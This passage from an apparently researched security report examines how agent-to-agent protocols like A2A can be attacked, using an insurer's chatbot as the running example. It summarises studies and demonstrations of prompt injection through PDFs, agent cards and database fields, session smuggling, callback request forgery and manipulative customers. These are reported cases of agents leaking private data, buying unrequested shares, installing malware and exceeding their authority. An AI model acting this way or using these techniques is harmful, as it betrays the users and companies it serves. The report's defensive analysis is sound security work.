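Checking for duplicate messages is optional. Each message has an ID that the server can use to recognise a repeat, but the sender chooses the ID, so an attacker can get around the check by writing a new message with a new ID for each attempt.

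### Follow-up turns

The insurer's server can answer at once or create a task and give it an ID. A task begins as submitted, moves to working, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, after which it accepts no further messages. The server can also pause a task because the chatbot needs authorisation or more information, such as the value of Maria's sound system.

The distributor's agent sends its login again with the answer, so the server verifies the same account as before. The answer can be free text. It usually carries the task ID and a context ID, which links all the tasks in one conversation. The server must reject a message if the two IDs don't belong together, and must check that the caller is allowed to use the task. Ghumare adds that having a task ID should not be enough to grant access.

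Ghumare also warns that servers should not distinguish between a task that doesn't exist and one that belongs to another user, because the difference would let an attacker find valid IDs by guessing. The specification contains the same guidance, but it also gives an attempt to open another user's task as an example of a "permission denied" error, which would confirm that the task exists.

MCP has a weaker rule for its own tasks. Mindgard's *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* warns that anyone who holds an MCP task ID can read the result, insert responses and cancel the task. A proposal for the extension included a sentence requiring servers to check permissions on every task request, but Mindgard found that the sentence was missing from the specification published on 28 July 2026. Mindgard sells AI security services. Its finding concerns the wording of the standard,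 so a company that checks every request anyway doesn't have the problem.

A2A's stronger rule still leaves a gap when a distributor has many customers. Maria's conversation and a stranger's both belong to the distributor's account, so the account has permission to continue either. If the distributor's agent mixes up the context IDs, or an injection makes it use the wrong one, the stranger could ask the chatbot about details that Maria gave. To prevent this, the insurer has to tie each conversation to an end user as well as to an account.

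Old text can also return through the context ID, which lets a new task inherit the history of earlier tasks in the same conversation. The specification encourages agents to use this history. A hidden line in Maria's PDF might therefore still be in the chatbot's context when she comes back the next day to change her address. Companies may eventually delete old conversations, but the specification sets no deadline for doing so.

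### Pauses for authorisation

Suppose Maria wants to change the bank account for her claim payments. The chatbot can pause the task and ask for authorisation, and the distributor's agent can pass the request to her. An attacker would benefit if the chatbot resumed the task as soon as the agent wrote that Maria had agreed.

The current draft of the standard, as quoted in AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), forbids agents from treating the pause as permission. But the protocol "does not define the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the approval that follows, so the insurer must decide whether the approval covers one account number or any change, how long it lasts, and how Maria can withdraw it. Ghumare warns against assuming that a credential obtained during one pause also covers later messages in the same task.

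Version 1.0 recommends that the approval reach the insurer through a separate secure channel. Maria could, for example, confirm the new account number on the insurer's own login page. Companies can also agree to send credentials inside the messages, and a product example from MuleSoft includes an access token in the message body. The specification warns that this can expose the credential to every agent in a chain, and recommends making the credential usable only by the agent that requested it.

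### Callback addresses

Some tasks take hours, such as when an employee has to assess Maria's van before the insurer can give a price. The distributor's agent can keep asking for the result or hold a connection open. It can also register a callback address, where the insurer's server sends each update. The agent therefore chooses where the insurer's server sends these requests.

An attacker can use the callback address for request forgery. His target might be an administration service that accepts requests without a login from any machine on the insurer's internal network. He starts a task and gives the service's internal address as his callback. When the task changes state, the insurer's server sends the update to the service, which may act on it because it came from inside the network. The attack works without prompt injection if the server doesn't check the callback address.

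The attacker controls only part of the request. He chooses the credentials that the server puts in the header, and his messages may influence the text of the update, but the request always has A2A's format for task updates. The internal service sends its answer to the insurer's server, not to him. He might still learn which internal addresses exist, for example if the server reports an error sooner for some addresses than for others.

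Under the specification, servers "should" reject private and local addresses and, where appropriate, accept only addresses on an approved list, so a server can skip these checks and still comply. The private ranges it lists are all IPv4, the older form of internet address, so a filter copied from the list could miss internal addresses in the newer IPv6. A filter can also fail if it checks a domain name only at registration, because an attacker can later point the name at an internal address. The server needs to check again before each delivery and should not follow redirects.

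Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* requires an OAuth permission to register a callback address, which identifies the account that registered it but doesn't make the address safe. An insurer that works with a few distributors could agree on a callback address with each and refuse all others. It could also leave callbacks switched off, since they are optional, and let clients ask for updates.

### Ways to identify the visitor

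The simplest credential identifies only the distributor. In OAuth 2.0's client credentials flow, the distributor's software proves to a login server that it knows a secret, receives a token, and shows the token to the insurer. A valid token proves that the login server issued it to the distributor's account. It doesn't name a customer, and in most systems anyone with a copy can use it. Mutual TLS makes theft harder because the distributor never has to send its private key to anyone.

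The insurer needs evidence of delegated authority, the agent's limited right to act for Maria. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines a token that can name Maria in one field and the distributor's agent, as the party acting for her, in another. If the request has passed through several agents, the token can also list the earlier ones, but a server must not base its decision about access on them.

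Such a token proves that its issuer vouches for Maria and the agent. If Maria logged in on the insurer's own page and approved the distributor's access, the insurer knows that she, or somebody with her password, agreed. If the distributor issued the token after its own login, the insurer is relying on the distributor's word, though it can later prove that the distributor vouched for them. In both cases, the token doesn't prove that Maria made the request in the message. If she let the agent manage her policy in March, it could use that permission to cancel her cover by mistake in June.

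A visitor to the public chat window may have no contract or login, but signed web requests can at least identify the company that runs the agent. HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard from 2024, lets software sign selected parts of a web request, and a set of IETF drafts called Web Bot Auth applies this to bots. The operator publishes its public key, so a website can check that a request came from, say, Meta's agent.

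A signature of this kind covers only the parts of a request that the sender chose to sign. The 2025 Web Bot Auth drafts required signing the website's address and the signature's validity period, but not the body of the request, where a chat message would normally be. Many chat windows also send messages over a connection that stays open after the first web request, and a signature on that request doesn't cover them. Even if the operator signed every message, the insurer would know which company runs the agent but not which person is using it.

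Payment protocols add the customer's signature. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, a mandate is a signed record of what a customer has authorised. If Maria is present for the purchase, the seller signs the items and the price, and she signs to approve them. If she is not present, she signs conditions in advance, such as what the agent may buy and by when. Ghumare notes that payment authorisation runs separately from A2A, alongside it.

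A mandate for a specific purchase gives the insurer better evidence than a general token, because it shows that Maria's key signed these terms. This would help in a dispute if a distributor's agent bought a policy when she only wanted a price. It doesn't help with claims or policy lookups, which aren't purchases. In the 2025 version, the mandate that a customer signs in advance also contains a plain-language description of what she wants, which her agent writes and she confirms. Her signature shows that she approved the description, but the insurer's model still reads it as free text.

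### A verified sender with a hostile note

Suppose the insurer has set up its identity checks well. A falling branch has damaged Maria's van, and she files a claim through the distributor with a note from her garage. Somebody at the garage has hidden a line in the note for any AI system that reads it. The line contains an instruction to pay the full repair bill and a false claim that the insurer has already approved it.

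The distributor's agent presents a valid certificate. Its token comes from the insurer's login page, has not expired, and names both Maria and the distributor. The task and the conversation belong to Maria. The agent has signed the whole message, including the note, so the insurer can tell that nobody altered it on the way. All these checks give the correct result, because the message did come from the distributor's agent on Maria's behalf.

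The insurer's program then adds the note to the model's context. If the model follows the garage's instruction in the note and the chatbot has a tool for approving claims, the insurer pays a bill that no employee has approved. The identity checks could not have caught the instruction because it was already in the note when the agent signed it.

They can still limit the damage. The insurer can run each tool with Maria's permissions instead of the chatbot's. Maria can file a claim but can't approve one, so if the model calls the approval tool, the call fails. For the same reason, the chatbot can't read her neighbour's policy. This works only if the payment system and the policy database check her token, or if a conventional program checks it before passing on the model's call. The insurer loses this protection if it checks the token only when the message arrives and then lets the chatbot use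 an account with access to everything.

Checking Maria's permissions doesn't stop the chatbot from taking actions she is allowed to take but didn't ask for. If she is allowed to change the bank account for her claim payments, a hidden instruction could make the chatbot change it in her name. A token valid only for filing this claim would prevent that.

The token also helps the insurer investigate, because it contains both Maria's name and the distributor's. But the insurer should not assume that Maria is the attacker, because the garage wrote the line. The insurer can find out who wrote it only if it has kept the original note.

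While it investigates, the insurer can revoke Maria's token and leave the distributor's other customers connected. Some servers check a token with its issuer each time they receive it, so revocation takes effect at once. Others accept a token until it expires, so a revoked one-hour token may keep working for most of an hour. The insurer can also set a message limit for each customer, so that a dishonest customer who makes 1,000 attempts would reach his own limit instead of going unnoticed in the distributor's traffic, unless he can open many accounts.

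## Controlled experiments on agents facing a hostile agent or customer

Researchers test how easily an attacker can manipulate a chatbot by building a test agent with invented records and tools and then attacking it. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker reached a stated goal. Rates from different experiments are hard to compare because some researchers count successful conversations, while others count a model as vulnerable after a single success.

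Some of the experiments test a visitor's assistant against a hostile service, but an insurer needs to know how its own chatbot copes with a hostile visitor.

### Customers who want an exception

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) tested customer-service agents against customers who lie to get something the company's policy forbids, which is the kind of attack that concerns an insurer. The lying customer was also a language model, so it closely resembles a hostile outside agent connecting to the chatbot.

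Nakash and colleagues started from τ-bench, an existing test in which one model plays an airline or shop customer and another plays the service agent. The service agent has a written policy and tools that change bookings or orders in a database. τ-bench measures how well the agent serves a cooperative customer, so they had to find tasks the agent should refuse. For the airline, they ran an agent without the policy on all 50 tasks and inspected every action the policy would have forbidden. This gave them 20 cases, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. For the shop, they added a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before sensitive actions, and a tool for doing so, which produced 30 cases. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action.

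Their attacking system, CRAFT, divides the work among four roles, each played by a language model:

1. One reads the company's policy and picks out the rules that stand in the way of the request.
2. Another plans a false premise that would get around those rules, for example that the customer bought cancellation insurance.
3. Another lists true facts that the customer should leave out, such as the type of fare.
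4. The last holds the conversation, for up to 30 turns, and adjusts to the agent's replies.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both attacker and service agent, CRAFT succeeded in 70% of the airline runs. Emotional pressure succeeded in 50%, a direct prompt injection in 47.5%, and a well-known all-purpose jailbreak in 35%. A simulated customer who asked for the forbidden action without any strategy still got it in 42.5% of runs. That result may worry an insurer more than the 70%, because a chatbot like this one might also grant a request that the policy forbids when an honest distributor's agent passes it on.

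Nakash and colleagues ran each case four times and also reported the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen runs succeeds. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the chance is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Suppose two of the four runs of a case succeeded and *k* is two. Only one of the six possible pairs contains no success, so the chance is 5/6, or about 83%. The results below are for CRAFT with GPT-4o as the attacker:

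| Model behind the service agent | Airline, one try | Airline, four tries | Shop, one try | Shop, four tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 85.0% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 80.0% | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.5% | 90.0% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.8% | 85.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 80.0% | 100.0% | 31.7% | 46.7% |

Allowing four tries raised the success rate from 70% to 85%, with all four failing in three of the 20 airline cases. If the tries were independent, the rate would have risen to more than 99%.

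The results differ much more between the airline and the shop than between most of the models. A likely reason is that the airline's rules depend on facts a customer can misstate, such as why she is cancelling, while the shop's rule requires one definite step before the agent acts. An insurer has both kinds of rule, such as "waive the fee in cases of hardship" (like the airline's) and "authenticate the customer before changing her bank details" (like the shop's).

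CRAFT had the whole policy, which an outsider would not have if the insurer kept its claims-handling rules private. Without the role that analyses the policy, CRAFT succeeded against GPT-4o 55% of the time, down from 70%. Keeping the rules secret would therefore help somewhat, though 55% is still high. The test is also small, since each airline percentage in the one-try column comes from 80 conversations.

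### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which people attacked a much wider range of agents. Gray Swan AI hosted it in March and April 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute was a sponsor and coordinated the judging. Nearly 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their stated rules. The competition covered 44 scenarios with simulated tools and used 22 models from eight companies. In one scenario, a user of a medical assistant tried to get another patient's records, much as a dishonest customer might ask an insurer's chatbot for a neighbour's policy.

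The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 of them (around 3.4%) succeeded. The published attack success rate is higher, at 12.7%, because it is the number of successes divided by the number of user sessions, and a session could include several attempts. Every model broke its rules repeatedly in every scenario, though Anthropic's Claude models resisted the attacks best.

Indirect injections, which hide text in outside data, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, against 5.7% for direct requests. When the goal was a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. An insurer can't assume the indirect rates apply to Maria's PDF, because the hostile text in the competition sat in material the agent processed as data, such as log entries. The distributor's agent may instead copy the PDF into its own message, which A2A labels as coming from the user. It is uncertain whether the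 insurer's model would treat the text more like a document or more like a request.

The organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attack per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all scenarios. A beginner's own attacks would succeed less often, because the collected ones had already worked at least once. But attackers can share attacks that work, and software can send a stored collection as easily as a single message.

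Attacks also carried over from one model to another, especially those that participants had developed against the more resistant models. One template, in which the attacker changed only the goal, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. This weakens a defence that blocks an account after a few dozen strange requests, because an attacker can practise on a similar model elsewhere and contact the insurer only when he has an attack that works.

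The common methods all disguised where text came from. Some attackers imitated the company's standing instructions, or imitated the model's own reasoning to make it look as if the model had already approved the request. Others pretended the session had restarted with new information about the user. A connecting agent can use any of these methods because it controls the full text of its messages.

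### A service that asks for too much

*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) also studies conversations between two agents, but here the service's agent attacks the visitor's. A user's assistant contacts an outside agent to plan a trip, buy a house or arrange insurance. The outside agent has a genuine list of 158 to 184 options for each task, but it also tries to get private information or make the assistant misuse its tools. The assistant can read the user's e-mails, calendar, and medical and financial records. It can also send e-mails, change appointments and cancel policies.

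The outside agent usually begins by being helpful, offering suitable options once the assistant explains what the user wants. By the second or third turn, they have part of a plan, and the agent asks for something more with a reason that fits the task. In one housing example, it asks exactly who visits the family and how often, so that it can recommend the right guest room. The assistant should reply that the family needs a guest room, but it may instead look up and send the visitors' names and the city they come from.

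Attacks on the assistant's tools develop similarly. In one example, a user asks the assistant to schedule property viewings around important appointments. The outside agent suggests cancelling a fertility consultation and a counselling session to reduce stress during the purchase. The assistant has a legitimate reason to use the calendar, and the suggestion sounds considerate, but cancelling the appointments would defeat the purpose of the user's request. Gomaa and colleagues found that successful attacks often used official-sounding phrases such as "standard protocol" or presented a destructive action as an improvement.

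The test contains 611 attacks on privacy and 253 on security. An attack on privacy succeeds if the assistant reveals specific details from the user's files. An attack on security succeeds if the assistant takes the unauthorised action or chooses the option that the outside agent is pushing. The results for travel planning were as follows:

| Model behind the assistant | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Share of the plan completed |
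|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

The last column is from the privacy tests. The assistants that completed more of the plan tended to leak more, although Claude Sonnet 4 completed nearly all of the plan with few security failures. GPT-5 judged every conversation, including its own. It had a list of the exact details to look for, which leaves less room for favouritism than an open-ended judgement.

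Leaks were more common when a request was close to the conversation's topic. In the insurance conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked 94% of details that were somewhat relevant to the task but that it should have shared only in general terms. It also leaked 83% of details that were on topic but unnecessary, and 58% of details unrelated to insurance. The leak rate for health data was 96% in insurance conversations and 50% in real estate ones. The model seems to have shared details based on whether they fitted the conversation rather than whether the other side needed them.

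An insurer's chatbot has to make the same judgement when a visitor asks it for information. For example, a distributor's agent might say it needs to know who else holds a policy at Maria's address, to avoid insuring the van twice. Health, claims and household details always sound relevant to insurance, so a chatbot that judges requests by relevance would have little reason to refuse. A distributor under contract can also cite compliance rules or standard procedure more convincingly than an anonymous visitor. The experiment by Nakash and colleagues supports this part of the comparison, because false premises and persistence also worked there when an outsider used them against a company's agent.

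The percentages do not carry over to an insurer's chatbot. A user's assistant has to reveal something about the user to get a useful plan, so refusing can mean failing the whole task. An insurer's chatbot can quote for Maria's van without telling the distributor anything about other customers. The assistant also had free access to the user's entire mailbox, while an insurer can keep most records out of the chatbot's reach. Finally, the assistants could not check the outside agent's claims against a trusted source, but the insurer's chatbot often can. If a visitor says that Maria's policy covers rented equipment, the chatbot can check the database. These differences should make the chatbot easier to protect. But a mistake could do more harm, since a chatbot with broad access has every customer's data, while the assistant has only one person's.

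### Instructions from another agent

A hostile person and a hostile agent can send the same words, but a model might be more willing to follow them when another agent sends them. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested this on agents that could run commands on a computer. The attacker's aim was to make the agent install malware. In the version online in May 2026, which covers 18 models from July 2025 or earlier, they report results for these routes:

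- The attacker sent the malicious request to the agent directly. This worked on 17 models.
- The attacker hid the request in a document that the agent later retrieved for an innocent user. This worked on 15.
- One agent retrieved the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent, which could run it. This worked on all 18.

The document and both agents belonged to one system, so this was not an attack by one company's agent on another's. But the third route follows the same pattern as a hidden line passing from Maria's PDF through the distributor's agent to the insurer's chatbot.

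Lupinacci and colleagues tried six versions of the malicious prompt, with up to three runs each, and called a model vulnerable if any run succeeded. A model could therefore resist 17 of 18 runs and still count as vulnerable. This rule alone doesn't explain the result for the third route, because one of the six prompts worked on all 18 models. Llama 4, the only model that had resisted both other routes, also ran the malware when the command came from another agent.

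The paper's experiment doesn't establish its conclusion that models treat other agents as trustworthy, because the sender wasn't the only thing that changed. The second agent had been told to carry out the first agent's instructions. The direct requests also contained urgent and suspicious wording, while the first agent passed on only the command. A person who sent the same plain command to an agent with the same job might have succeeded just as often.

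A smaller test with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash supports this doubt. Lupinacci and colleagues replaced full access to the computer with a tool that only checks whether another machine responds. The attacker tried to add a command to the network address the tool expects. This worked on all three models when the attacker sent the command directly or hid it in a document. It failed when the command came from another agent, because the second agent extracted the address and dropped the rest. When the researchers used a file-search tool that can also start other programs, the attack through another agent worked again on all three models.

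In these tests, the tool's capabilities mattered at least as much as who sent the request. An insurer should be more concerned about a chatbot instructed to carry out whatever a distributor's agent requests than about any general tendency of models to trust each other.

### Leaks through an employee's permissions

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) extracted private records from a system whose agents could read only what the current user was allowed to see. The attacker is an outsider, as in the attacks this report covers, but the attack works through stored text and reaches agents that serve the company's own employees.

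The test system has a central agent, called an orchestrator, that gives jobs to specialist agents. One specialist searches a database of employees and another sends e-mails. The database has a public table and a private table with social security numbers. An attacker without access to the private table can't get the numbers by questioning the system, because the database agent can't read that table on the attacker's behalf. But the attacker can place an instruction in a text field of the public table. Later, an employee who does have access asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent reads the hidden instruction along with the answer and retrieves the private numbers using the employee's permissions. It then tells the orchestrator that the numbers must be sent to a certain address, and the e-mail agent sends them.

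Naik and colleagues ran this experiment 3,000 times on each of five models, using ten attacks in two versions, five harmless questions and databases of three sizes. They counted a theft as successful only if the right data reached the attacker's address, and measured the average number of employee questions per successful theft. Depending on the attack version and database size, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini leaked data once in every 4 to 9 questions on average, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in 17 to 56. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked once in 500 questions in one configuration and never in the others. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked data in this set-up and often flagged the attack text as suspicious.

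Naik and colleagues calculate that a company with 100 employees would lose data within about five days even if only one question in 500 caused a leak, assuming each employee asks one question a day. Knowing how the database was organised helped the attacker little, so an insurer can't rely on keeping that secret. Worse answers were one sign of an attack. GPT-4.1 answered at least 92% of the harmless questions correctly without an attack, but only 62% to 78% with one.

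Using the strongest model did not by itself protect the system. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator but GPT-4.1-mini ran the specialist agents, the attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1-mini had rephrased the hidden instruction, so the text that reached Claude Sonnet 4 no longer looked suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4 also failed occasionally when it filled every role and the attacker told it to copy the private data into the public table. Naik and colleagues suspect that its training against phishing helps it recognise an unfamiliar e-mail address, but they have not tested this.

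Both results matter for an insurer. Maria's permissions can protect the neighbour's policy while the chatbot talks to her, but her message may later be stored in a claims file that an employee's AI assistant searches with much wider access. A distributor's agent that summarises Maria's PDF could, like GPT-4.1-mini, remove the odd wording that would have helped the insurer's model detect an attack.

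### Attacks on the A2A software

Some attacks on an agent connection exploit the software around the model. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, tried six attacks on sample applications from the A2A project in travel, health care and finance. They belong to different directions:

| Attack | Who attacks whom | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Forged agent card | A fake service attacks the visitor | The visitor fails to pick the real card from among ten forgeries |
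| Hidden abilities | A service attacks the system that uses it | The system does its normal tasks noticeably worse |
| Script in a returned file | A service attacks the user's browser | The browser runs the script |
| Endless referral | A requester attacks a group of agents | The agents pass the work around until time runs out |
| Flood of unfinished tasks | A visitor attacks the service | The number of paused tasks exceeds a set limit and disrupts the service |
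| Request forgery through a file address | A visitor attacks the service | The server fetches an internal file and returns a marker hidden in it |

The last three are the most relevant to an insurer. In the flood, the visitor starts many tasks that make the chatbot ask for more information, then never answers. Each task stays open and takes up capacity, so Maria may have to wait or get an error. In the endless referral, the visitor words a request so that an insurer's specialist agents keep sending it to each other for improvement.

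The file-address attack can do more harm than the callback attack, in which the internal system's answer goes to the insurer's server. In the file-address attack, the visitor sends the address of an internal file as if it were an ordinary attachment, and the server may include the file's contents in its reply to him.

Li and colleagues report that several of the attacks succeeded every time. But developers publish sample applications to show how a protocol works, and a company that opens an endpoint to the public would probably limit open tasks and check file addresses. The results therefore apply most directly to a company that deploys a copied sample without these protections. They are also easier to act on than the results about language models, because ordinary code can refuse an internal address without interpreting a sentence.

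### Bad bargains and breaches

A connecting agent may also try to get a better deal, as buyers normally do, and the selling agent can lose money this way without any security failure. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which assistants shop for consumers and other agents sell for restaurants and building contractors. The assistants search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. At first, the assistants don't know the sellers' prices, and the sellers don't know the buyers' budgets.

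All the models Bansal and colleagues tested tended strongly to accept the first offer they received. A business gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from offering better quality. The buyers' agents did badly and the sellers benefited, the reverse of the insurer's concern. Sellers didn't have to lie or inject anything to benefit, and every agent stayed within its permissions. If models have the same habit when they sell, an insurer's chatbot might accept a buyer's first proposal too readily, but the experiment didn't measure that. Bansal and colleagues also mention earlier experiments with pairs of agents in which persuasion and personality affected the outcome.

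A bad bargain becomes a breach when the chatbot exceeds its authority. Suppose the insurer lets its chatbot waive up to £50 in fees to keep a customer. A distributor's agent that gets the full £50 every time has made a good bargain, and the insurer can lower the limit. If the same agent persuades the chatbot to waive £500, the chatbot has exceeded its authority, and the system that processes fees should have rejected the request. Outside agents have more room to persuade the chatbot on goodwill payments, fee waivers and claim settlements than on premiums set by a rating engine.

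Some published attack rates combine poor purchases with security breaches. About 61% of the security attacks by Gomaa and colleagues try to sell the user an expensive or unnecessary option, so part of their security rate measures poor purchases. The more serious attacks succeeded at least as often. In the insurance conversations, GPT-5 gave in to 66% of the attempts at overselling and 82% of the attempts to cancel or disrupt something the user had already arranged. It also sent every fraudulent e-mail, although there were too few of those cases for a reliable rate. The forbidden cancellations in the experiment by Nakash and colleagues are security breaches even when little money is at stake, because the airline had not authorized its agent to approve them.

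### Simulated tools, fixed attackers and older models

Most of these experiments used simulated tools. In the work by Gomaa and colleagues, a language model simulated the user's e-mail account and calendar, producing a plausible result whenever the assistant used them. A real payment system might refuse a transfer that the simulation accepted, so the published rates may be too high. But a real insurer also has old databases, exceptions and connections between departments that no test includes, and these can give an attacker further openings.

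The attackers' skill also varied less than it would in practice. CRAFT adapts within a conversation but carries nothing over from one run to the next. Gomaa and colleagues wrote the goals and justifications of their attacks in advance, with help from Claude Sonnet 4. Participants in the public competition could see at once whether an attempt had worked and try something else, and they eventually broke every model in every scenario. Tests with a fixed attacker may therefore underestimate the threat from a patient specialist. They also provide little information about ordinary customers, most of whom never try to manipulate a chatbot.

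All the models the researchers name date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced many of them. Newer models may resist these attacks better, but greater capability alone doesn't guarantee that. Capability had little connection with resistance in the competition, and the more capable assistants generally leaked more in the conversations that Gomaa and colleagues studied.

Claude Sonnet 4's resistance to attack varied widely between studies, depending on its tools, its instructions and the attacker's goal. It withstood every attack in the main set-up of Naik and colleagues. Across the three kinds of task that Gomaa and colleagues tested, 11% of the security attacks and 73% of the privacy attacks succeeded against it. It also installed the malware by every route that Lupinacci and colleagues tried. An insurer that wants to know how often attacks would succeed against its own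 chatbot would have to test it with its actual tools and permissions, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

Research has focused more on finding weaknesses than on testing defences. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, identified 44 works that mainly evaluate such systems. Of these, 42 test an attack or a failure, and only 16 of those also test a defence.

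## Attacks staged by security researchers

Security companies usually publish demonstrations, in which researchers set up a system and successfully attack it, and seldom publish success rates. A demonstration shows that an attack is possible and which tools and settings it needed. It doesn't show how likely the attack is, because the researchers chose the victim's configuration and rarely report how many attempts failed. The demonstrations below ran on agents that the researchers controlled, and most of the researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks.

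### Extra messages between a question and its answer

In October 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A session is a continuing exchange in which the agents remember what came before. A2A lets a remote agent ask for more information before it finishes a task, and a malicious one can abuse this:

1. A client agent sends an ordinary request to the remote agent.
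2. The remote agent doesn't answer yet. It sends the client further questions or instructions over several turns, and the client's model treats them as part of the job.
3. The remote agent then returns the answer that the client originally wanted, so the exchange appears normal.

The Japanese edition, Unit 42's *AIエージェントが暴走するとき* (2025), describes the set-up. The victim was a financial assistant running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with tools for reading a user's portfolio and profile and for buying and selling shares. The attacker was a research assistant, meant to find and summarise company news, running on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unit 42 adapted both from examples that Google publishes for developers.

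In the first demonstration, a user looked up his portfolio and then asked for a briefing on the AI market. The financial assistant passed the second request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant answered them, revealing its standing instructions, its tools and their required inputs, and the whole earlier conversation. The financial assistant's log has 17 entries between the request for news and the final summary.

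In the second demonstration, the research assistant used the same route to get the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had never asked for, then delivered the news summary. Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the victim had, either from public information or from an attack like the first one. The researchers could follow each step on a developer's screen, but a customer would normally have seen only the summary.

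Unit 42 states that it found no vulnerability in A2A itself. It argues that the same technique would work with any protocol that retains earlier turns, because developers often design agents to trust the agents they work with. It cites the malware study by Lupinacci and colleagues as evidence of this trust, but the study doesn't establish it. Whether or not developers often design agents this way, Unit 42's own demonstrations show that one financial assistant answered questions it should have refused.

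Unit 42 had not seen the attack used outside its tests and did not report a success rate. In an experiment by Gomaa and colleagues, a service's agent also attacked a visitor's assistant, and the results suggest that such leaks were common with models from the same year.

### What a hostile visitor could do with the same memory

The insurer's chatbot is the service, so the roles would be reversed and the attacker would be the connecting agent. That agent wouldn't need to hide its requests, because the chatbot is meant to take requests from agents that connect. It would also have less to steal from the conversation, since the chatbot would have been talking only to the attacker, whereas the financial assistant had been talking to its own user before the attack. Questions like those in the first demonstration might still reveal the chatbot's instructions and tools.

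The attacker could plant a false statement in the chatbot's memory early on and rely on it later. Suppose his agent asks for a van quote and mentions in its second message that the policyholder has already passed a telephone identity check. The chatbot thanks it and carries on with the quote. Ten turns later, the agent asks to change the bank account for claim payments. The context now contains both the claim about the identity check and the chatbot's acknowledgement, which the model may treat as a sign that the insurer accepted the claim. A filter that examines each message separately would find nothing unusual in either the remark or the request. Unit 42 didn't test attacks in this direction. The nearest evidence is that false premises succeeded in the experiment by Nakash and colleagues.

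The attacker has plenty of time to do this because, as *A2ABreak* points out, the loop in which a remote agent pauses, asks for information and resumes can repeat without limit. A visitor could keep giving incomplete answers, so the insurer would have to limit the number of repeats itself. The insurer could also store the result of a real identity check in a separate database field that the conversation can't change, and have the payment system read that field.

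An attacker would gain more from another customer's conversation. According to *A2ABreak*, the A2A specification doesn't bind a conversation's context to an owner, so an authenticated client could add a task to another client's context, read what is already there and influence what happens next. At the insurer, one distributor's agent could enter a conversation that Maria was having through a competing distributor. Unlike in a mix-up among one distributor's customers, the attacker would be using a separate account.

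The finding comes from an analysis of the specification's wording, and whether a real server is vulnerable depends on how its developers read the rules. The specification requires permission checks on every operation, so a company that applies them to contexts as well as tasks should be able to block the attack. The researchers used language models to turn the specification into a formal model and search it for flaws. The method's precision was 73.3% against expert review, so about a quarter of what it flagged was wrong. But the researchers considered this finding one of their two most severe and reported it to the A2A project, whose steering committee is working with them on the specification.

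### Agent cards that give orders

An attacker can also influence an agent through an agent card, before any conversation starts. When a host agent chooses a remote agent for a job, it typically puts the free text from several cards into its model's context, next to the host's instructions and the user's request. A sentence in a card can therefore work as a prompt injection.

In LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a consultant on the company's SpiderLabs team gives the simplest demonstration. He created four dummy agents on his own computer: one for weather, one for converting currencies, one that repeated its input, and a rogue. In the rogue's description, he wrote that it could do everything well and included an instruction to choose it every time. When he asked what a pound was worth in dollars, the host agent identified the currency agent as the most appropriate in its written reasoning,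 but chose the rogue because of its claim to priority. The rogue would then have received the user's data and could have returned a false exchange rate.

Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, from March 2026, demonstrates an attack that steals data rather than diverting a task. A host stored the agent cards of several remote agents before any user arrived. A traveller then asked it to book a hotel and supplied his name, dates and payment card details. The host put his request, its list of tools and the stored agent cards, word for word, into the model's context. One agent card contained an instruction to send booking data to the attacker's web address. The model planned to do that first and then pass the booking to the hotel agent as usual, and the host carried out the plan.

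The poisoned card in this test belonged to the hotel agent, but the host loads all its stored cards for every request, so a card from an agent with no part in the booking could presumably have had the same effect. The theft also depended on the host's tools, which included one for sending data to any web address and another for running code. A host that could send data only to a few approved addresses would have had no direct way to follow the instruction.

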